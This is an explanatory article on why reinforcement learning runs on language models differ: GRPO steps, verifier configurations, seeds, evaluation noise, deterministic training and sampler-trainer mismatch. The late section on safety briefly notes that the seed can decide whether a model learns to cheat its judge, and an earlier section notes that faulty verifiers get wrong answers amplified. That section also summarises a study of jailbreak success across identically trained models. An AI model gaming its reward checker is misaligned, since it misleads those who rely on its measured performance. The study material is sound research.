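# Why reinforcement learning runs on language models differ, and what the reward and verifier contribute

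## How a reinforcement learning run works and where runs can differ

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, a stage known as pretraining, and then usually learns to imitate worked examples. Reinforcement learning comes after that, when the model practises on tasks where its answers can be scored. Developers rely on this last stage for mathematical reasoning, programming and work with tools such as search engines.

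Much reinforcement learning on language models is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program or a judge model checks each response and returns a reward, often 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, traces the name to an open training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

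Two teams can train the same model on the same questions with the same named algorithm and still get models that score several points apart on a test, or one model that improves and another whose performance collapses. Run-to-run variance is the spread in results across training runs that share a stated recipe. Some of this variance is luck, but some of what looks like luck comes from unrecorded differences in settings. Telling the two apart requires knowing what happens inside a run.

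### One training step

A run repeats the same cycle hundreds or thousands of times. The version described below is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and most open reasoning models are now trained with some variant of it.

The program first draws a batch of prompts, such as a few dozen maths problems. A seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, decides their order, so two runs with different seeds can differ from this first step. *LODESTAR* (2026) studied a question-answering system with one component trained by reinforcement learning. Its three main runs used the same 1,939 training questions, and their seeds changed only how the questions were grouped and ordered.

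Next, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, using a fast inference engine called the sampler. The policy is whatever is being trained, in this case the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses. Each response is a rollout; for an agent, a rollout is the whole sequence of its actions. The sampler picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to the model's probabilities, which adds more randomness to the run. The engine's version, the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is), and the cap on response length also affect the responses, and a paper may report none of them.

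The verifier then checks whether each response is correct. It may be an answer-matching rule, a test suite or a judge model. Other code finds the final answer in the text, tidies its format, combines multiple rewards and handles crashes during checking. The reward pipeline is everything between a rollout and its training signal, including the environment an agent acts in. Its configuration can greatly affect which answers are accepted. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Libraries can also handle failures differently. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) found that a library called Verifiers turns an error in the reward code into a reward of zero, while TRL, a training library from the company Hugging Face, treats a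 missing reward as "not a number".

Rewards become advantages. The advantage of a response is how much better it scored than its baseline, and in GRPO the baseline is the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

r_i is the reward of response i, G is the number of responses to the prompt, "mean" and "std" are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* has no ε; later implementations add it. If two responses out of eight are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt in that step. PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, trains a second network of similar size to estimate the baseline.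 GRPO doesn't need this network, but it needs many samples per prompt because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage consists entirely of a comparison with the other responses.

The trainer, a separate program that computes gradients, now changes the weights so that tokens in responses with positive advantage become more probable and tokens in the others less so. It keeps track of how far it has moved through a ratio for each token:

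ρ_i,t = π_θ(o_i,t | q, o_i,<t) / π_old(o_i,t | q, o_i,<t)

The prompt is q, the t-th token of response i is o_i,t, and o_i,<t stands for the tokens before it. The numerator is the probability that the policy with its current weights θ gives to that token, and the denominator is the probability under the older policy that wrote it. For each token the trainer tries to increase

min( ρ_i,t · A_i , clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A_i )

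where "clip" forces the ratio into the band from 1 − c to 1 + c, with c at 0.2, for instance. (Many papers write c as ε as well, though it has nothing to do with the ε in the advantage.) The effect is a limit on greed. Once a good token has become 20% more probable than it was at sampling time, raising it further earns nothing, and the same holds for pushing a bad token down by more than 20%. *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The name of this penalty is the KL term, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence that measures the drift.

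Even with only one update per batch, the ratio is usually not exactly 1, although the numerator and denominator refer to the same weights and should be equal. The sampler and trainer are different programs that round their arithmetic differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This gap is called the training-inference mismatch.

Finally, the trainer sends the new weights to the sampler and the cycle starts again. Runs can also differ in how this handover works. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which the trainer sends new weights as soon as they are ready, without waiting for the sampler to finish the responses it is writing. A response can then begin under one version of the model and end under another, and which responses do so presumably depends on how fast the machines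 happen to be running.

### Chance and undeclared differences

Differences between runs are due to chance if they remain when two people follow the same complete instructions. They come from the seed, whose value is arbitrary, and from the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the last digits of a sum. An undeclared difference comes from a setting that someone could have reported but didn't, such as an engine version, a length cap, a verifier configuration or a framework default.

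Runs with the same seed can still differ. *LODESTAR* includes a fourth run that repeats one of its three seeds. The order of floating-point additions, the sampling of rollouts, and the distribution of reward-scoring jobs across devices still differed between the two runs. The average score changed by 0.0010, compared with a standard deviation of 0.0054 across the three data seeds. One repeat is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but it shows that "seed 42" in that study fixed the order of the questions but not the model's sampled answers.

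The name of an algorithm specifies even less. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with a simpler method that imitates the model's own correct answers, and gives an unusually full list of its settings, down to library versions. Its version of GRPO is recognisably the same algorithm as the original, but most of the settings are different.

| Setting | *DeepSeekMath* | *Is it RL or Data?* |
|---|---|---|
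| Responses per prompt | 64 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00005 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.04 | 0 |
| Averaging of the loss | within each response, then across responses | over all tokens together |
| Updates per batch of rollouts | 1 | 1 |

Both works report these values, so a reader can account for them. This is harder when a paper reports only "GRPO, default settings", because defaults change. In Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the current documentation for TRL, the default β is 0, the loss is no longer divided by the length of each response as it was in the original GRPO, and a correction for the training-inference mismatch is on by default when the library uses the vLLM inference engine. The default β used to be different. In a forum thread, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, one participant explained a training log by multiplying the logged divergence by "0.04 (default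 beta)", and the product nearly matched the reported loss. A forum post is a weak source, but the match is hard to explain otherwise. If two people ran the same short script some months apart, before and after the default changed, the first would have trained with the KL penalty and the second without it, and the script would not show the difference.

Repeating a run measures chance and leaves undeclared differences untouched. Write Y for a run's final score and h for all the settings nobody declared. The total variance of scores across laboratories then splits in two:

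Var(Y) = E[ Var(Y | h) ] + Var( E[Y | h] )

The first term is the spread among runs with the same hidden settings, averaged over those settings. The second is the spread in average score across different hidden settings. A laboratory that runs twenty seeds holds h constant, so it can estimate the spread among runs for its own settings, but it can't estimate the second term however many seeds it adds.

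*Is it RL or Data?* measured how test results for finished models, rather than training runs, vary between machines. With sampling switched off, so that the model always takes its most probable token, re-testing a model on the same machine reproduced all 1,396 responses byte for byte, which means repeated tests there would have shown no spread. On a different machine, 6–10% of the problems changed outcome, which moved accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points on the main test and 5.0 on a test of unfamiliar problems. These shifts were small compared with the gaps between GRPO and the competing method, but about as large as several of the other effects studied.

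Hidden settings do not always change a conclusion. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) compares GRPO with on-policy distillation (OPD), in which a stronger model grades the student's responses token by token. It repeats the comparison in two versions of one training framework and again in an unrelated framework with a different student model, and GRPO was more efficient every time. A ranking is coarser than a score, though, and can stay the same even when every score changes. Khatri and colleagues similarly found that the way a recipe averages its loss or normalises its advantages mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling and hardly changed the ceiling, whereas the type of loss and the batch size did change it. Two runs that differ only in speed will look different if both stop at step 300, even though they might have reached the same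 result with more training.

### Why small differences grow

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own samples, so its current behavior determines what data it trains on next. A behavior that appears by chance early in a run and earns a reward becomes more frequent. In ordinary supervised training, the examples stay the same whatever the model does.

Suppose only one method solves a hard problem, and the policy tries that method 5% of the time. A group of eight responses contains it at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. If it appears once in a run's group, that response gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the method becomes more likely. If it never appears, all eight rewards are zero and the group doesn't change the policy. Two runs that differ in this way have different chances of finding the method the next time the problem comes up. With 64 responses per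 prompt, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the probability of seeing the method at least once is 96%, so most runs would sample it the first time they saw the problem.

A single chance event will often have little lasting effect, because a batch holds many prompts and a useful method tends to appear somewhere in it. Chance should matter more when a behaviour is rare across all prompts or when two behaviours are closely balanced. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

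In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) show how sharp the amplification can be. They pretrained small models from scratch on mixtures of maths datasets with recognisably different formats, then applied reinforcement learning (mostly PPO). Within the first pass over the training questions, the models settled almost entirely on one format. One model began with 62% of its answers in the code style of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in that of TinyGSM, and ended up writing in TinyGSM style. A second model, which had seen twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, began with a similar mix but ended up writing in OpenMathInstruct1 style. It reached a lower final accuracy, although its TinyGSM answers had been the more accurate ones at the start. The two models had different weights, so this doesn't prove that a seed alone could change the outcome, but it does mean that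 the visible mix of behaviours at the start is a poor guide to which one will dominate. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the losing format, so the value of β, whose default changed in TRL, also controls how completely one format displaces the others.

Some methods use no answer key. They count the policy's own majority answer as correct, so the policy is rewarded for whatever it already says most often. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory and experiment that rewards of this kind sharpen the model's initial preferences, which helps when those preferences are right and fails badly when they are wrong. In the paper's runs, the timing of collapse, a lasting fall in true performance, depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. Much of the time, then, training amplifies tendencies the model already had and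 would do so under any seed, which limits how much of the difference between runs can be attributed to chance.

### The debate before language models

Researchers debated how much runs differ a decade ago, when they were training simulated robots and video game players. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings but different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as though they came from different algorithms. Henderson and colleagues separated intrinsic sources of variation, such as seeds, from extrinsic ones, such as codebases. The extrinsic effects were no smaller: three implementations of one algorithm, on the same task with the same network size, scored 1,939, 834 and 205. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018)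 points out that all the papers they had reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studied individual sources of randomness separately. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, then ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and drew small samples from the results to imitate the data behind a typical paper. Papers in the field normally used three to ten runs, but estimating the usual median score precisely took about 50 to 100, and at least one published ranking may have been the wrong way round. Since few groups can do that many runs, Agarwal and colleagues asked researchers to report intervals instead of single numbers.

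Averages can also hide how results are distributed across runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. Only about a third of the resulting distributions were compatible with a bell curve. On one task, 30% of the PPO runs failed outright, and the usual range of one standard deviation either side of the mean did not reach the cluster of failures. At that failure rate, someone who tries three seeds has a 34% chance of seeing no failures.

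Those systems started from random weights and had to discover by luck that moving forward was rewarded. A language model starts from a strong pretrained policy that can already solve some of the problems, and every run of a recipe normally begins from the same weights, which removes one large source of randomness. Chance then mainly affects which existing habits grow and how fast, so the spread between runs can be small. For models trained on programming problems, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations across three seeds of at most about half a percentage point at 32 billion parameters and roughly 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion.

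The difference between seeds can also be large. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), one reward gave partial credit for overlap with the right answer. With this reward, performance on one seed fell sharply between steps 130 and 190, while on another seed the model's score on held-out questions rose from 0.092 before training to 0.352. The first run stopped at step 230 and the second at step 310, so their different lengths may explain some of the gap between their final scores.

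## How far repeated runs of one recipe spread

Long reinforcement learning runs are expensive, so many papers report only one. Khatri and colleagues ran their ScaleRL recipe three times to find out how large a difference between two runs has to be to be meaningful. Each run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems for about 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). They compared the runs by their ceiling, the pass rate that a run would approach with unlimited training, and estimated a margin of error of ±0.02.

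Since no run goes on for ever, the ceiling has to come from a fitted curve:

R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_C is the pass rate after an amount of compute C, R_0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. To get points for the fit, Khatri and colleagues had the model answer 1,000 held-out questions 16 times each, every 100 training steps. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, where the fit is unstable, fitted the curve to the data up to 8,000 GPU-hours, and checked that the remaining half of the run followed the prediction.

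A score at a given step depends on both how high a run can go and how fast it gets there. Suppose two runs start at 0.20 with a ceiling of 0.61 and B = 2, but one reaches its midpoint at 2,000 GPU-hours and the other at 3,000. After 4,000 hours they score 0.53 and 0.46, but by 16,000 hours the gap has nearly closed, at 0.604 and 0.596. Early rankings can even reverse. In the ScaleRL experiments, runs with small batches looked better at first but ended lower.

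Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of an early version of the recipe from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain more than four times the ±0.02 margin. When Khatri and colleagues removed single components from the finished recipe, most versions ended at ceilings too similar to rank, given that margin. However, the margin comes from only three runs of a recipe that its designers chose partly for its stability. Some of the settings they tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and there is no reason to expect repeated runs of those to agree as closely.

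Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on agents in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, the paper of the open project OpenThoughts-Agent. They trained an 8-billion-parameter terminal agent three times on short programming problems, using RLOO, a close relative of GRPO. Average scores ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the benchmarks used during development and from 26.5% to 28.5% on unfamiliar ones, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.0 points.

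These runs were near-replicates, but the team saved the models at different training steps and used another learning rate for one run, so the spread probably slightly overstates the variation due to chance. Although the paper names the exact versions of its code, it leaves unclear which learning rate was the default. It describes the odd run as departing from the default by using 0.000005, but its list of hyperparameters gives 0.000005 as the main recipe's setting.

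Raoof and colleagues also compared eight sources of training problems, with one run for each. The best source averaged 21.7% and the runner-up 17.4%, a gap much larger than the spread between replicates. The bottom six were within 2.1 points of each other, so repeating the runs could easily change their order.

### Similar scores, different behaviour

Runs with nearly the same test score can still behave differently. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The model reasons in writing before it decides. To test whether the decision depends on that reasoning, they measured how often the decision changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway, and how often it changed when they replaced all of the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. The dependence gap is the second rate minus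 the first. A positive gap means the model keeps its original decision more often with half of its reasoning than with filler. For the model before reinforcement learning, the rates were 0.277 with the reasoning cut off and 0.403 with filler, a gap of +0.126.

Mendi and Bent then trained with GRPO under two rewards, using three seeds for each. The first rewarded only correct decisions, and the second added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning.

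| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Accuracy plus dependence bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

With accuracy as the only reward, the effect changed sign between seeds. Each of these six gaps is statistically significant on its own (the negative one has p = 0.0015), but the test only accounts for variation between conversations given to the same trained model, not variation between training runs. If there had been only one run per reward, there would have been nine possible pairs of results, of which six favour the bonus, two favour plain accuracy and one is a tie. The difference between the two means is 0.056, with a standard error of about 0.055, so even three seeds per reward are too few to tell whether the bonus makes a difference.

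*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) similarly corrects one of its own claims. An earlier draft had reported that after one training update, a computer-using agent made a particular click in 0 of 14 cases. Across five seeds, the rate of that click was 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, so the original zero was a low draw. The same five runs all scored near 1 on another skill, recognising that a task was finished. Run-to-run variance therefore depends on what is measured as much as on the recipe, and low variance on one measurement doesn't imply low variance on another.

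The paper also estimates how often a published gain would have the wrong sign if training runs varied this much, and concludes that a single-run comparison would be close to a coin flip. That fits gains of a few points. But for the largest gains it considers, around 0.2 in task success, a standard deviation of 0.35 would give the wrong sign about a third of the time. The calculation also takes its standard deviation from a single click, and overall task success may well vary less between runs.

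Safety behaviour matters more than most things a benchmark measures, and the seed can affect whether a model learns to cheat its judge at all. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is a large repeated-run study of safety from outside reinforcement learning. Chang, Kuo and colleagues started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave each model the same safety training under two seeds, teaching it first to imitate good answers and then to learn from pairs of better and worse ones. They then tested each resulting model on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get a harmful request past a model's refusals.

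Attacks succeeded on nearly the same prompts for two models that shared a base but had different safety-training seeds, with a correlation of 0.984 between their per-prompt success rates. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models came from different pretraining runs on the same data. This is mildly encouraging for reinforcement learning, where repeated runs usually start from one base model. But the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same in only 67% of pairs that differed only in safety-training seed, partly because each template was tested on just 5 to 24 prompts. The seed also accounted for 19% of the variance in models' overall attack success rates. Reinforcement learning could plausibly make two runs differ more, since each trains on its own samples, but the study provides no evidence on that.

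Some training collapses are caused by the recipe rather than by an unlucky seed. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) studies training in which the model takes many update steps on responses from an older version of itself, until the reward suddenly drops. It repeats the runs of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with three seeds. At each learning rate, all three seeds collapsed in the same batch of rollouts, and their average rewards before the collapse agreed to within 0.02. Each batch covered 32 update steps, so the exact timing could still have differed slightly. When a recipe pushes training this strongly towards failure, the seed makes little difference, so it makes sense to check whether another seed avoids the collapse before blaming the seed.

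### Training noise and evaluation noise

A reported score varies for two reasons: training again gives a different model, and testing one model again gives a different score. Write S for the score from one test of one trained model, and θ for that model's weights. Then

Var(S) = Var( E[S | θ] ) + E[ Var(S | θ) ] = σ²_train + σ²_eval

σ²_train is the variance in true ability between trained models, and σ²_eval is the variance between repeated tests of the same model. Averaging m independent tests of each model shrinks the total to σ²_train + σ²_eval / m. Extra tests therefore remove evaluation noise and leave training noise exactly where it was.

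The size of the test puts a limit on evaluation noise. If a model answers N questions once each and solves question i with probability p_i, then

σ²_eval = (1/N²) · Σ p_i(1 − p_i) ≤ p̄(1 − p̄) / N

where p̄ is the model's average success rate. The variance reaches the limit when every question is equally hard, and falls well below it when the model nearly always solves some questions and nearly always fails others. At a success rate of 30%, the limit on the standard deviation is 8.4 points for a test of 30 questions and 2.0 points for one of 500.

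AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition that was for a while the standard test for reasoning models, has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested nine reasoning models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between tests on small benchmarks. (Independent sampling on 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the upper figure probably describes the gap between the highest and lowest results.) Several published improvements over a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell within the range of scores that the original model got when tested repeatedly. Hochlehnert and colleagues advised averaging at least ten tests. They also found that moving one model between five computing clusters changed its AIME score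 by up to 8 points.

Larger tests reduce the spread between runs but do not remove it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. They combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times over the whole benchmark. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.8 points, below the limit of about 2 points for 500 tasks. No training took place between these runs, so an improvement of two or three points from a single evaluation of each model could come entirely from randomness in the evaluation.

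Raoof and colleagues conclude that most of the variation on single benchmarks among the OpenThoughts-Agent replicates comes from evaluation noise. When they ran their main trained model through every benchmark twice, the two results differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on a finance benchmark with 50 tasks. Across the three training runs, scores varied by only 1.5 points on the full SWE-Bench Verified, but by 2.7 to 5.3 points on the smaller unfamiliar benchmarks. If they are right, the true training noise in that pipeline may be less than the 0.8 and 1.0 points they report.

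In ScaleRL, by contrast, each measurement on the curves comes from 16,000 answers, which keeps its sampling noise below 0.4 points. Most of the ±2-point margin on the ceiling must therefore come from variation in training or from error in extrapolating the curve.

### The same recipe with the same seed

Runs that share a seed can still differ, and *LODESTAR* provides only limited evidence that the difference is small. Runs with three data seeds scored 0.5343, 0.5283 and 0.5390, and a repeat of the first scored 0.5333, a gap of 0.0010. A gap that small would turn up about one time in ten even if same-seed runs varied as much as runs with new seeds. The task is also unusually narrow. The policy learns to write one short sentence for another model's prompt, and runs that produce similar sentences will score alike.

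Chang and colleagues ran a more thorough test, though on pretraining, and their result points the other way. They repeated one run twice with the same seed, bit-identical starting weights, and the same data in the same order. They then compared which jailbreaks worked on the models after safety training. Models from the reruns correlated with those from the original at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different pretraining seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a single pretraining run. Keeping the seed therefore preserved very little of what made that run distinctive. The two reruns used the same type of hardware and software, yet they matched each other (0.851) only slightly better than they matched the original. Pretraining covered 100 billion tokens, far more than a typical reinforcement learning run, so small differences had a long time to grow.

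These small differences come from rounding. A computer stores a number with limited precision and rounds after each addition, so the result of a sum depends on the order of its terms. In bfloat16, a format that many language models use, the numbers just above 256 go up in steps of 2. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which the format can't store, so the result rounds to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the two 1s are added together first, the total is 258. Formats with more digits have the same problem, but in less significant digits.

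The order of additions changes with how busy the machine is. An inference engine processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many requests arrive together. With a large batch, each processor core can compute a whole sum alone. With a small batch, that would leave many cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and combines the partial results. The other prompts in a batch can therefore change a response. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this dependence on batch size as the main reason inference servers give varying answers at temperature 0. It sent one question to a large open model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers.

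*From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (2026) separates rounding from other kinds of randomness. It studies a mixture-of-experts model, in which several specialised sub-networks process each token and the model adds up their outputs. Different orders of addition led to different continuations of a story. For each of ten fixed orders, two replays produced exactly the same 64 tokens, so the variation came from the order of addition. The replays used one machine and short texts, so they don't show that the result would hold on different hardware.

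Rounding usually changes a probability too little to affect which token is picked, unless two tokens are almost equally likely or the random number that picks the token falls right at a boundary. In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two attempts at the same bug in the web framework Django, both at temperature 0, had identical text for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". One agent looked inside a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task. During training, these attempts would have earned rewards of 0 and 1, and the update would have pushed the policy in different directions, so every later response would have come from a slightly different model.

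Setting the temperature to 0 mostly delays the point at which two runs diverge. For one model in that study, two runs typically first differed at the 5th token with normal sampling and at the 56th with temperature 0. The spread in scores did not shrink. Reinforcement learning needs a temperature above 0 anyway, because the model would learn nothing from a group of identical responses.

### Deterministic training

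Software can remove these differences, though it runs somewhat slower. Thinking Machines Lab does this with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two matrices. A batch-invariant kernel splits and orders its sums the same way whatever the batch size, which leaves some cores idle when the batch is small. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers in the lab's test were identical.

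An identical training run needs more than that, as the documentation of verl, a widely used open-source training library, makes clear. By default, two verl runs with the same configuration can produce different reward curves. Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, describe a mode that removes the differences in five places:

- The trainer uses deterministic versions of its mathematical operations wherever they exist.
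- Every process receives the same environment settings, including one that fixes the order in which Python goes through certain collections.
- The sampler uses batch-invariant kernels and resets its random numbers for each request.
- Each request gets a fixed priority and a fixed route to a server, so that its place in the queue no longer depends on when it arrived.
- If a separate model computes the reward, it handles one response at a time.

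The deterministic mode slows training by 10–30%, and by much more with a reward model. It doesn't cover agents that act over several turns, because their tools' response times vary slightly between runs, which changes the order in which requests reach the sampler. Hu and colleagues regard this as inherent to such work. Some operations also have no deterministic version, and for these the software only prints a warning. Hu and colleagues recommend the mode for debugging, for research, and for checking that a code change has no hidden effect on training. It is very useful for these purposes because the team can replay a failed run step by step.

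A deterministic run is still only one draw from the distribution of possible runs. Repeating it ten times with the same seed gives a spread of zero, which doesn't show how much results vary across seeds or whether that seed was a lucky one.

It is tempting to think that giving two recipes the same seed at least makes their comparison fair, as if both had faced the same luck. The variance of the difference between recipes X and Y is

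Var(S_X − S_Y) = Var(S_X) + Var(S_Y) − 2·Cov(S_X, S_Y)

so a shared seed helps only if it makes the two scores rise and fall together. It may do that early in training. Once the updates differ, the models write different responses and the same random numbers pick different tokens. Chang and colleagues looked for a lasting effect of this kind in pretraining and found none: sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, gave correlations of 0.822, against 0.823 for sharing neither. Deterministic runs can prove that a change in the code altered a result, but almost any change will alter it somehow. Estimating the average effect still takes several seeds.

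### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose someone trains n runs of an old recipe and n of a new one, and the scores in each group have standard deviation σ. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of σ·√(2/n). To detect a true gain of Δ reliably, Δ has to be large enough compared with this error, which leads to

n = 2σ²(z_α/2 + z_β)² / Δ²

z_α/2 is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level. z_β is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. Together they make (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. With σ = 5 points, a gain of 5 points needs 2 × 25 × 7.85 / 25 = 15.7, so 16 runs of each recipe. The number grows with the square of σ/Δ, so halving the gain quadruples the bill.

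| Standard deviation between scores | 5-point gain | 3-point gain | 2-point gain | 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 points | 16 | 44 | 99 | 393 |
| 1.5 points | 2 | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| 1.0 point | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.8 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The lower two rows use the standard deviations of the OpenThoughts-Agent replicates. The row for 1.5 points uses the median evaluation noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, and its run counts match their own calculation for evaluating an agent. Very small entries are too optimistic because the formula treats σ as known, and σ can't be estimated from a single run.

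One test on a small maths benchmark can produce a standard deviation of about 5 points without any training noise. If σ_train = 1 and σ_eval = 5, detecting a 2-point gain takes 103 runs of each recipe with one test per trained model. With 16 tests per model, the total variance σ² falls from 26 to 1 + 25/16, or about 2.6, and the number of runs needed falls to 11. With a perfectly precise test it would be 4. Testing a finished model again usually takes much less compute than training another, so when evaluation noise is this large, a group with a limited budget should reduce it first.

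Groups working with large runs can realistically test only for large effects, such as the 9-point gain from higher precision. If we read the ±0.02 for ScaleRL as a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 2-point difference in ceiling takes 16 runs of each recipe. At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, one recipe would take 256,000 GPU-hours, more than half of what Khatri and colleagues used for their entire study.

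An estimate of σ from three runs is imprecise. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.8 points measured on three runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true value from 0.4 to 5.0. The same three results are therefore consistent with both the top and bottom rows of the table, which require 99 and 3 runs respectively for a 2-point gain. If some runs collapse, the bell curve is the wrong model and the average hides the collapses, so the individual scores of all runs are more useful to a reader than a mean with an error bar.

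## Numerical disagreement between the sampling engine and the trainer

Batch-invariant kernels, which make a sampler repeatable, can also help it match the trainer's token probabilities. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) used these kernels in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* to test whether the training-inference mismatch can ruin a run by itself. They built a sampler called VeXact, which matches those probabilities bit for bit, and compared it with the standard engine vLLM.

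Unlike an ordinary inference engine, VeXact runs the same model code as the trainer, and both use batch-invariant kernels. Zhong and colleagues describe the mismatch as the only difference between the runs they compare. That may be slightly too strong, because the trainer also runs VeXact's kernels, which could change the trainer's rounding. But different rounding in the trainer alone seems unlikely to explain results as large as theirs.

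The main comparison used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and REINFORCE, a simple relative of GRPO that makes one update per batch and doesn't clip. Without clipping, nothing in the algorithm could mask the effect of the mismatch. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, but noise is unlikely to explain a 47-point gap in validation reward. Each sampler had only one run at this model size, so the exact difference is uncertain, though a model with 1.7 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

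### How a small gap biases training

For one sampled token y_t that follows the text h_t, the gap is

e_t = log p_old(y_t | h_t) − log q(y_t | h_t)

where q is the sampler's probability and p_old is the trainer's probability with the same weights. The average size of e_t is tiny. In the experiments on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, though, the largest gap in a batch sometimes came close to 1, which means that one program gave a token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did. Zhong and colleagues also show a case in which the two programs would have written different text. The sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most probable next token was a colon and a line break.

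The update rule assumes that the policy being trained wrote the responses. Such data are called on-policy, and data from any other policy are off-policy. Suppose the model has to choose between two equally good tokens, A and B, and every response earns a reward of 1. The trainer gives each token a probability of 0.5, but the sampler gives 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Training adjusts one number, the log-odds of A. Each time the sampler picks A, the update pushes that number up by 0.5, and each time it picks B, the update pushes it down by 0.5. If the trainer's own probabilities had picked the tokens, the pushes would cancel on average. With the sampler's probabilities the average push is

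0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1

so the model learns to prefer A, although A is no better than B. The weights were identical and the responses were fresh, yet the data were off-policy.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this push drift. They split the average update at each position into two parts:

E_q[R·s] = E_q[R]·E_q[s] + Cov_q(R, s)

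R is the reward or advantage, and s is the score, the direction to move the weights to make the sampled token more probable. The covariance contains the information about which tokens led to reward. The other term, the drift, depends on the rewards only through their average and disappears when the sampler and trainer agree.
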